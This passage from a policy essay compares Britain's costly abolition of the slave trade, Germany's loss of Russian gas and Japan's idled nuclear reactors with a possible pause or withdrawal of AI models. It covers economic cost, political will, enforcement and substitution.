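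| Source of loss | Yearly share of national income |
|---|---|
| The slave trade itself, including goods supplied to traders | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Navy, diplomacy and courts | 0.05% |

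The items add up to 1.95%, 0.17 percentage points more than the published total. The total may leave out exports to West Africa, which could overlap with the goods supplied to slave traders. It may instead leave out compensation and customs revenue, which together come to the same amount.

Enforcement made up about 3% of the estimated cost. Most of the rest was business that Britain gave up, which is much harder to measure than spending. Merchants who left the slave trade could use their ships and money for other business, so the estimate is too high unless it subtracts what they earned from it. Giving up business may also have provoked less opposition than a new tax would have, because few people notice money they never made. A halt to AI training would have the same advantage with the public, but not with investors.

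Other countries took over much of what Britain gave up. In the 35 years after the ban, sugar output in the British West Indies fell by nearly 25%, while output in competing slave economies rose by more than 210%. Opponents of an American AI pause fear that China would gain in the same way. Britain could tolerate the loss partly because sugar did not make Cuba and Brazil a military threat, whereas a country that fell behind in AI might become militarily weaker than its rival.

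About 5,000 Britons also died in the campaign, mostly from disease, by Kaufmann and Pape's count. Sullivan, in *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade*, puts the deaths at around 2,000, but that figure covers only seamen, while Kaufmann and Pape's includes soldiers and officials.

### Why Britain paid

The ban took twenty years to enact. Abolitionists began a national campaign in 1787, and in 1791 and 1792 they sent Parliament petitions with about 390,000 signatures. The House of Commons passed a bill in 1792, but the House of Lords shelved it. The French Revolution then made any reform look dangerous. Mullen's *Henry Dundas* (2021) lists other explanations historians have offered for the delay, including divided cabinets, royal hostility and the West India interest (the planters and merchants who profited from the colonies).

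By 1807 Britain had a new government that favoured abolition, and its naval victory at Trafalgar had removed the threat of a French invasion. Blackburn adds in *Gunboat Abolitionism* that British politicians expected the United States to end slave imports the following year and did not want the Americans to get the moral credit.

The West India interest lost, although small groups with a lot at stake often win such contests. It had only about 20 to 36 reliable votes in the Commons, so it needed other conservatives to defend it, and by 1807 too few were willing to.

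Kaufmann and Pape trace Britain's willingness to pay to religion. Most committed abolitionists were Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers. Many believed God punished whole nations for their sins, and they saw slavery as part of a wider corruption that included the aristocracy and the established church. Warnings about lost exports had little effect on people who feared divine punishment. In 1789, 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the slave trade even though they expected abolition to cost them sales in Africa.

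After the electoral reform of 1832, Dissenters made up only about 21% of voters. But the two main parties were only 4 to 16 percentage points apart in the elections from 1835 to 1857, so either could lose power by offending Dissenters. When the Whig government tried in 1841 to cut the duties that kept out foreign sugar grown by slaves, 33 of its own members of Parliament deserted it and it fell.

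Kaufmann and Pape call this kind of bargain a "saintly logroll", in which a party adopts the activists' cause for votes or legitimacy, although the activists promise it nothing on other issues. They developed the theory from this one case, so the case cannot also confirm it. But Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, whose study is summarised in Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), found that ideology was the main factor in Parliament's votes on whether to keep the naval patrols, which supports the emphasis on conviction.

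A minority worried about AI could gain similar power in a closely divided country, but only if its members would change their vote over the issue. Polls show that many Americans want AI to develop more cautiously, but they don't show that these people would abandon their party over it.

Abolitionists could also describe a harm that was already happening, while the worst dangers of AI are still predictions. But even an obvious harm was not enough to make everyone act. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown points out in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change* that people may hold a value without feeling compelled to act on it, and many who thought the slave trade was evil did nothing.

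Support for the campaign weakened when it raised food prices. Protecting British sugar from slave-grown competition cost consumers at least £5 million a year between 1835 and 1846. Parliament then gave foreign sugar equal treatment, which increased the demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba. Parliament had conceded cheap sugar, the closest parallel in this case to use dependence on AI, but it kept the patrols off Africa. In 1850 a motion to end them failed by 232 votes to 154, after the prime minister and foreign secretary had threatened to resign.

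### Buying out the slave owners

The 1807 law ended Britain's part in the trade but did not free anyone already enslaved. In 1833 Parliament passed an act to emancipate more than 800,000 people in the colonies and gave their owners £20 million. That was about 40% of a year's government spending, according to HM Treasury's *Slavery Abolition Act 1833* (2018), or about 5% of the economy's output. The enslaved people received nothing and had to work for their former owners without pay during an "apprenticeship" of up to six years, though public pressure ended this in 1838.

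The government borrowed £15 million from a group of financiers led by Nathan Rothschild and Moses Montefiore and paid the remaining £5 million in government stock (Anson and Bennett, 2022, *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43*). The government finished repaying the debt only in 2015. The Treasury attributes the delay to the type of bond, which had no fixed repayment date, and not to the size of the debt.

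Most abolitionists opposed the payment because they denied that anyone could own a person. Parliament approved it largely because its mostly upper-class members did not want to set a precedent against private property. The government had a huge majority in favour of emancipation, so it might have passed the measure with a smaller sum, but many of those votes came from men who wanted property owners paid.

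Governments could also compensate AI companies, as the proposed treaty on superintelligence suggests for chips. But 5% of American output is roughly $1.5 trillion, less than the $2 trillion or more that investors expected Anthropic alone to be worth when it went public. Paying for chips and cancelled buildings would cost far less than paying shareholders for the profits they had hoped for.

It also helped that Britain had banned slave imports 26 years before it agreed to pay slave owners, so they could not increase the bill by bringing in more people from Africa. AI companies that expected a buyout could keep ordering chips at the government's eventual expense, unless the government set an early cut-off date for claims.

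### Enforcing the ban at sea

The 1807 Act barred British subjects from the slave trade, closed the West Indian colonies to new slaves, and stopped foreign slave ships from using British ports. Stopping them elsewhere was much harder. During the Napoleonic Wars the Royal Navy could seize enemy slave ships under the laws of war. But in 1817, after the wars had ended, a British judge ruled in *Le Louis* that the navy had no general right to search foreign ships in peacetime.

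Britain therefore needed a separate treaty with each country. It wanted each treaty to let the two navies search each other's merchant ships and to send captured vessels before mixed courts, with judges from both countries. It also wanted these courts to condemn ships clearly equipped to carry slaves, even if they were empty when caught.

Slave traders responded by sailing under the flag of any country that refused searches, often the United States. John MacMillan's *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012) describes other methods, including fast ships, old ships used as decoys, and insurance against capture. One historian whom MacMillan cites estimates that the navy stopped only about 10% of the traffic.

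The Royal Navy's West Africa Squadron did most of the policing. Britain kept fewer than ten ships on patrol there before 1835 and about thirty from 1844. At its peak the squadron had up to 36 ships and more than 4,000 men, according to The Conversation's *Royal Navy sailors were appalled by conditions on slave ships*.

Over sixty years the squadron seized about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. Yet traders landed some 2.25 million Africans in the Americas between 1811 and 1860, about 15 for every person the squadron freed. Britain achieved more than the captures show, because its patrols and diplomacy also discouraged voyages. The historian David Eltis estimates that without British pressure traders would have shipped about 290,000 more people. If Britain's own trade had stayed legal, it would have added at least 250,000 people between 1811 and 1830.

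### Portugal and Brazil give way

By the late 1830s Britain had begun to act without other countries' consent. In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships, and three years later Portugal accepted a treaty that satisfied Britain.

Brazil outlawed the slave trade in 1831 but did not enforce the law, and imports of enslaved people grew. In 1845 Parliament let the navy seize Brazilian slave ships and try them in British courts. By June 1850 British warships were entering Brazilian harbours, and one exchanged fire with a fort. Brazil's leaders decided in July to end the trade, and they had almost eliminated it by 1853.

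MacMillan argues that British warships only partly explain why Brazil suppressed the slave trade. In the 1830s Brazil was too unstable to enforce a ban, but by 1850 it had a stronger government. Its leaders feared that a conflict with Britain would ruin trade, encourage slave revolts, and leave them vulnerable in a coming war with Argentina. British ships could attack a harbour, but only Brazilian officials could police the long coast permanently. An AI agreement would probably also need help from local officials, since a country that gave in to foreign pressure could still let its companies train models in secret.

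Britain had the world's strongest navy but did not force powerful countries to comply. It backed down when the United States resisted searches in 1841 and 1858. The United States accepted mutual searches only in 1862. Cuba, the last large market, banned slave imports in 1867. No country today has as much power over foreign data centres as Britain had over foreign ships, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons.

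AI is also harder to police than the slave trade. A captain could not easily hide hundreds of captives from a boarding party, and even an empty slave ship carried equipment that revealed its purpose. A data centre used for forbidden training gives no such obvious sign, and a finished model is even easier to hide.

The slave-trade patrols could do good while missing most of their targets, because they freed the people on every ship they stopped. Limits on ordinary AI uses might also do good when only partly enforced, since withdrawing each harmful system would help somebody. But a ban on superintelligence could fail completely if one project escaped it, and it could not take the 43 years that Britain needed to end the trade to Brazil.

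## Two energy sources withdrawn: Russian gas in Europe and nuclear power in Japan

Losing an energy source affects almost every business at once. That makes it a closer parallel to losing an AI system that firms already use than Britain's abolition of the slave trade, after which most people in Britain could carry on working as before. Japan's nuclear reactors went idle after the Fukushima accident of March 2011, and Germany lost its Russian gas in the summer of 2022. Neither government had set out to ban a fuel it relied on, so the two cases are better evidence about whether an economy can manage without something than about whether politicians will dare to take it away.

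### Germany's gas and the warnings of collapse

Before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russia supplied about 45% of the European Union's gas, according to Kommersant's *ЕК* (2026). Germany was more exposed because it got 55% of its gas from Russia, mostly by pipeline, and had no terminal for liquefied natural gas (LNG), which arrives by ship.

The head of the chemical company BASF warned that a cutoff of Russian gas could cause Germany's worst crisis since the Second World War. Chancellor Olaf Scholz said that "entire branches of industry would have to shut down", as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Substitutes Are Everywhere* (2023). Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations forecast that output would fall by 6% to 12%.

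*What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022), published less than two weeks after the invasion, forecast a much smaller loss of 0.5% to 3% in the first year. It assumed other suppliers could replace only 5 of the 55 percentage points. Power stations could burn coal instead of gas, which would free nearly 20 more. Households, factories and services would then have to manage with about 30% less gas.

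### Why small amounts of substitution matter

The output lost in a shortage depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily users can replace a scarce input. If the elasticity is zero, every product needs a fixed amount of gas, so an economy that loses a fifth of its gas also loses a fifth of its output, because the workers and machines that used the missing gas sit idle.

A simplified model shows how much this changes when users can replace even a little gas:

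Y = [ α × g^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is output as a share of its former level, and g is the share of gas still available. α is gas's normal share of national spending, about 1% in Germany, and σ is the elasticity. If a fifth of the gas disappears, g is 0.8. With σ at 0.05, the exponent on g is −19, and 0.8 to the power −19 is about 69. The bracket comes to 0.01 × 69 + 0.99, or 1.68. Raising that to the power −1/19 gives 0.973, so output falls by 2.7% instead of 20%.

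The loss is so much smaller because gas is a small part of total spending. Even replacing it at a very high price per unit would use up little of the economy's income. If gas made up 2% of spending, the same shortage would reduce output by about 4.5%.

The table applies the formula to two sizes of shortage.

| Elasticity | Loss of output with 20% less gas | Loss of output with 30% less gas |
|---|---|---|
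| 0 | 20% | 30% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 2.3% |

Bachmann and colleagues used 0.1 for their 30% shortage. They considered this cautious because published estimates for households and industry ranged from 0.2 to 0.5. But with a value of 0.05, the same model would have produced a loss close to the most pessimistic forecasts. The economists and their critics were arguing over the difference between 0.05 and 0.1, which nobody could have measured reliably in advance.

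The economists also estimated the loss with a more detailed model of 40 countries and 30 industries, and found it to be only 0.2% to 0.3%. Geerolf (2023), in *The “Baqaee-Farhi Approach” and a Russian Gas Embargo*, objected that this method was strongly biased towards finding small effects. The objection has some force because the estimate depends heavily on the elasticities the modeller chooses.

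Industry leaders may still have been sincere when they said nothing could replace gas. A glass furnace may be unable to run on any other fuel, but a drinks company can buy bottles from a foreign factory. The whole economy therefore has more ways to adapt than any single plant, and businesses find more of them over time.

### What happened when the gas stopped

Germany kept importing Russian gas, partly because it feared the damage from stopping, but Russia cut the supply, reducing flows through the Nord Stream 1 pipeline in June 2022 and stopping them on August 31. Explosions wrecked the pipeline four weeks later. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) later compared the original forecast with the results. Moll and Schularick had helped write that forecast, so they had a stake in the answer, but most of their figures come from official statistics.

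| | Forecast in March 2022 | Result, July 2022 to March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra gas from other suppliers, as a share of normal consumption | 5% | 33% |
| Gas saved in power stations, as a share of normal consumption | Nearly 20% | Almost none |
| Reduction in gas used by everyone else | 30% | 22% |
| Output | 0.5% to 3% lower over a year than without the cutoff | Fell 0.4% in late 2022, then stagnated |

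Industry used 26% less gas than in previous years. Production fell by close to 20% in energy-intensive sectors such as chemicals, paper and metals, but only slightly in the rest of industry. BASF cut production of ammonia, which takes a lot of gas to make, at its main German site and brought in supplies from its plants abroad.

These results rule out the worst forecasts. If the cutoff had reduced output by 12%, Germany's economy would have had to be on course to grow by about 12% without it. The results support the exact range in *What if?* less strongly, because the shortage was milder than the economists had assumed, largely because Norway and LNG suppliers sold Germany far more gas than the economists had expected.

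The adjustment was also expensive for the state. Germany authorised up to €200 billion of borrowing to soften the effects of the energy crisis, although it spent much less, and it nationalised Uniper, its largest gas importer. A forecast of lost output leaves out most of this spending, because a subsidy moves money from taxpayers to gas users without reducing what the country produces.

The design of the subsidies mattered as much as their size. If the price of gas rose from 5 cents to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, a household that normally used 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would see its annual bill rise from €500 to €2,500. A price cap of 12 cents would have reduced the bill to €1,200, but the household would have saved only 12 cents for each kilowatt-hour it cut. Germany's "gas price brake" instead paid such a household a fixed €1,040, based on its past use, so it still saved the full 25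 cents.

Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, argued that the forecast came true partly because of good policy, since its method assumes that prices keep giving people a reason to save energy. A government that shielded users completely from a shortage would remove much of their reason to find substitutes.

Moll and colleagues also calculated that Germany could have stopped importing Russian gas at the end of March 2022. Its gas stores were about 65% full when the next winter ended, and without the Russian gas bought from April to August they would still have been about 25% full. They assumed that nothing else would have changed, although an embargo might have pushed prices higher. But the calculation suggests that German leaders overestimated how much their economy needed the gas, and so rejected a restriction it could have survived.

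### The EU turns the loss into law

By 2025 the EU was importing 75% less Russian gas than in 2021, according to The Kyiv Independent's *EU gives final approval to ban on Russian gas by 2027* (2026). Russia still supplied about 13% of the EU's gas imports, much of it as LNG. In January 2026 the EU adopted a law to end the remaining Russian imports, although Hungary and Slovakia opposed it and Hungary announced a legal challenge, as Agence Europe's *European ministers approve regulation for definitive end to Russian gas imports* reports.

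The EU made the ban harder to undo by passing it as an ordinary regulation instead of a sanction. EU sanctions lapse unless every member state agrees to renew them every six months, so Hungary could have blocked the ban. A regulation needs only a large majority to pass and stays in force until lawmakers change it. Dan Jørgensen, the EU's energy commissioner, says the ban will remain even if there is peace in Ukraine.

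The ban takes effect in stages, according to The Brussels Times' *EU takes next step towards ending natural gas imports from Russia* (2026). It applied to short-term LNG contracts from April 25, 2026, and to short-term pipeline gas contracts from June 17. Long-term LNG contracts must end by January 1, 2027, and long-term pipeline contracts by September 30, 2027, with a possible extension of about a month. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/261 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives no grace period to contracts signed after June 17, 2025, the date of the proposal. Otherwise, companies could have rushed to sign new contracts while lawmakers debated the ban.

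A second energy crisis began soon after the law passed. War with Iran disrupted gas shipments from the Gulf, and European prices rose by almost 200% between February and the autumn, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Kurz vor Russland-LNG-Verbot* (2026). 444's *Január 1-jétől nem jöhet több orosz cseppfolyós földgáz Európába* (2026) reports that the EU's gas stores were 74.6% full on November 1, compared with an average of 90.5% on that date in earlier years.

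Buyers stocked up on Russian gas before the ban. Imports of Russian LNG fell in August to their lowest level since the invasion, then rose by 60% in September (Temnycky, *Ρωσικό LNG*, 2026). The EU bought an estimated $11.2 billion of it over the first 11 months of 2026 (UA.News, *EU Russian LNG imports reach $11.2 billion before ban*, 2026), a sum that partly reflects higher prices.

Even so, the EU had not moved the January deadline by early December. It did agree to delay checks on methane leaks from imported fuel until 2029, after the United States and other suppliers lobbied against them. The law banning Russian gas lets the Commission suspend parts of the ban for up to four weeks in an emergency. It is not yet clear whether governments will find that sufficient in a cold winter.

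The EU banned Russian gas only after replacing most of that supply. By November 2026 Russia's share was down to about 10%, so the law was far easier to pass than it would have been in 2022. By contrast, governments that wait to restrict AI will probably grow more dependent on it each year.

### How Japan's reactors came to stand idle

Japan had 54 reactors, which produced about 30% of its electricity, when an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant on March 11, 2011. Each reactor had to stop for inspection about every 13 months, and by custom its owner sought the consent of local leaders before restarting it. After the accident that consent was very hard to get, so the reactors went offline one by one, without any law banning nuclear power, until the last stopped in May 2012. Two ran again for a little over a year, but Japan had no nuclear power from September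 2013 to August 2015.

This arrangement favoured opponents of nuclear power. A reactor stayed off until a new regulator and local leaders had all approved it, so opponents did not need a majority in parliament or a new law. The regulator also set much stricter safety standards, which added years to the process.

Japan burned more gas, oil and coal instead. It already had more LNG terminals than it needed, so it could import the extra gas without waiting to build new ones. The government also ordered large electricity users in eastern Japan to cut their peak demand by 15% in the summer of 2011. It later estimated that the extra fuel cost about ¥3.6 trillion in fiscal 2013, or roughly 0.7% of national output.

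Electricity prices rose by 10% to 40%, depending on how much each region had relied on nuclear power, according to a study by Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi that Bachmann and colleagues cite. Neidell and his co-authors also estimated that people heated their homes less as a result, and that the extra deaths from cold outnumbered deaths from the accident itself. If they are right, Japan could do without its reactors, but people died as a result, and few noticed because nobody could tell which deaths were due to higher electricity bills.

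### The long return

For more than a decade, polls by the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* found more people against restarting reactors than in favour. In February 2023, after the war in Ukraine had raised energy prices, 51% were in favour and 42% against. Two years later the government dropped its aim of reducing dependence on nuclear power. It now wants nuclear power to supply 20% of electricity by fiscal 2040, up from less than 10%. One reason, according to *Japan’s Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026), is the electricity that AI data centres will need.

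In January 2026 the Tokyo utility TEPCO, which also owns Fukushima Daiichi, restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, after almost 14 years. Japan had then restarted 15 of its 33 operable reactors, according to The Straits Times' *Japan’s TEPCO restarts world’s biggest nuclear plant* (2026). The other 21 of the country's original 54 reactors will never run again.

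Utilities had a strong financial reason to persist with nuclear power. The Japan News' *Restarted Reactor Key Milestone in Japan Energy Policy* (2026) reports that TEPCO's customers pay at least 10% more than those of two utilities that have restarted more reactors. Hokkaido Electric plans to cut household bills by 11% if its Tomari reactor restarts, which the company expects in 2027.

To win local support for restarting Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the government also promised to cover the full cost of evacuation roads around the plant, and TEPCO offered ¥100 billion for new businesses and jobs, according to *Japan’s Nuclear Power Plants in 2025* (2025). The prefecture then accepted the restart.

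Restarting was slow even with permission. TEPCO spent nearly ¥1.2 trillion on safety upgrades at the plant, and alarms interrupted the restart twice before commercial operation began on April 16. Half the reactor's staff had never worked at an operating plant, according to CNA's *Japan restarts operations at world’s largest nuclear plant* (2026).

Trust is still fragile. In September 2026 another utility, Chubu Electric, withdrew its application to restart two reactors at Hamaoka after admitting that it had falsified earthquake data. One company's misconduct can still keep its own reactors shut, but it no longer stops Japan's return to nuclear power.

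### Why one withdrawal is fading and the other may last

| | Russian gas in Germany | Nuclear power in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Who stopped it | Russia | Regulators and local leaders who withheld approval |
| Main substitutes | Norwegian gas, LNG and imported chemicals | LNG, oil and coal |
| Danger that justified keeping it off | A war that has not ended | An accident that has not happened again |
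| Main use of public money | Helping users cope without the gas | Winning local consent to bring reactors back |
| What could be switched back on | One intact Nord Stream line out of four | 33 operable reactors |

Both countries found substitutes, so substitutes alone cannot explain why Japan is returning to nuclear power while Germany has so far not returned to Russian gas. The danger from Russia is still in the news, whereas in Japan memories of Fukushima have faded and high electricity bills arrive every month. Japan also kept dozens of reactors that could earn money once approved, and every rise in fuel prices made restarting them more attractive.

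Germany has much less to switch back on, but doing so is still tempting. EconoTimes' *EU Says Russian Gas Phase-Out Will Stand Regardless of Ukraine War* (2026) cites an October 2026 Reuters report that American and Russian officials had discussed bringing an American investor into Nord Stream. An investor could profit if the gas flowed again, but the EU would first have to change its law.

### What could replace a withdrawn AI model?

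A firm that lost an AI model could use an older one, switch to another developer's, or have people do the work. In June 2026, programmers who lost Fable 5 mostly went back to an older Claude model, with little measurable effect on their output. By the gas formula, losing AI would have cost most firms little at the time, because it was a small part of their costs and fairly easy to replace.

Both conditions could change. As firms spend more on AI, its share of costs rises. AI also becomes harder to replace once firms have dismissed the people who did the work and redesigned it around the model. The inexperienced staff at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa show how practical knowledge disappears when nobody uses it for 14 years. A firm that replaced its customer-service department with AI could lose its practical knowledge faster, because its former employees would find other jobs.

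Older models are also an imperfect substitute for newer ones. Norwegian gas burns much like Russian gas, but an older model may be unable to do a task that a newer one handles well. Rival models help only if the restriction doesn't cover them. A ban on every model above some level of capability would remove the newest rivals at the same time, and firms would have to use weaker models or people instead.

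Advance notice would make withdrawing an AI model less disruptive, because users would have more time to find substitutes. The EU gave importers with long-term LNG contracts almost 11 months to find other suppliers. With that much warning, a bank could test an older model and hire staff. But notice would be dangerous if the model could do serious harm in the meantime, and customers might use it heavily before the deadline, as buyers of Russian LNG did.

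German companies coped partly by importing goods that other countries had made with gas, which was consistent with the aim of ending reliance on Russia. If one country withdrew an AI model, its firms could similarly buy software or legal work from foreign companies that still used it. The restriction would then cost little because much of the activity had moved abroad. Firms would not have that option under a worldwide ban.

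The gas forecasts could also lead readers to underestimate the financial damage from restricting AI. *What if?* left out damage that spreads through the financial system, and the economists added only a small safety margin for it. That was reasonable for gas, because stock market valuations did not depend on gas use continuing to grow. They do depend on expected growth in AI use, so falling share prices could do damage even if every user found a good substitute.

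A withdrawn model would be far easier to bring back than a reactor. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to customers the day after the government lifted its order, without rebuilding anything. As long as a company keeps a copy of the model and the chips to run it, it will have a reason to keep asking for permission to restore it. A government that wanted the withdrawal to last could, as Japan did with its reactors, keep the model off until a regulator approved its return. The restriction would then stay in place during any delay or disagreement.
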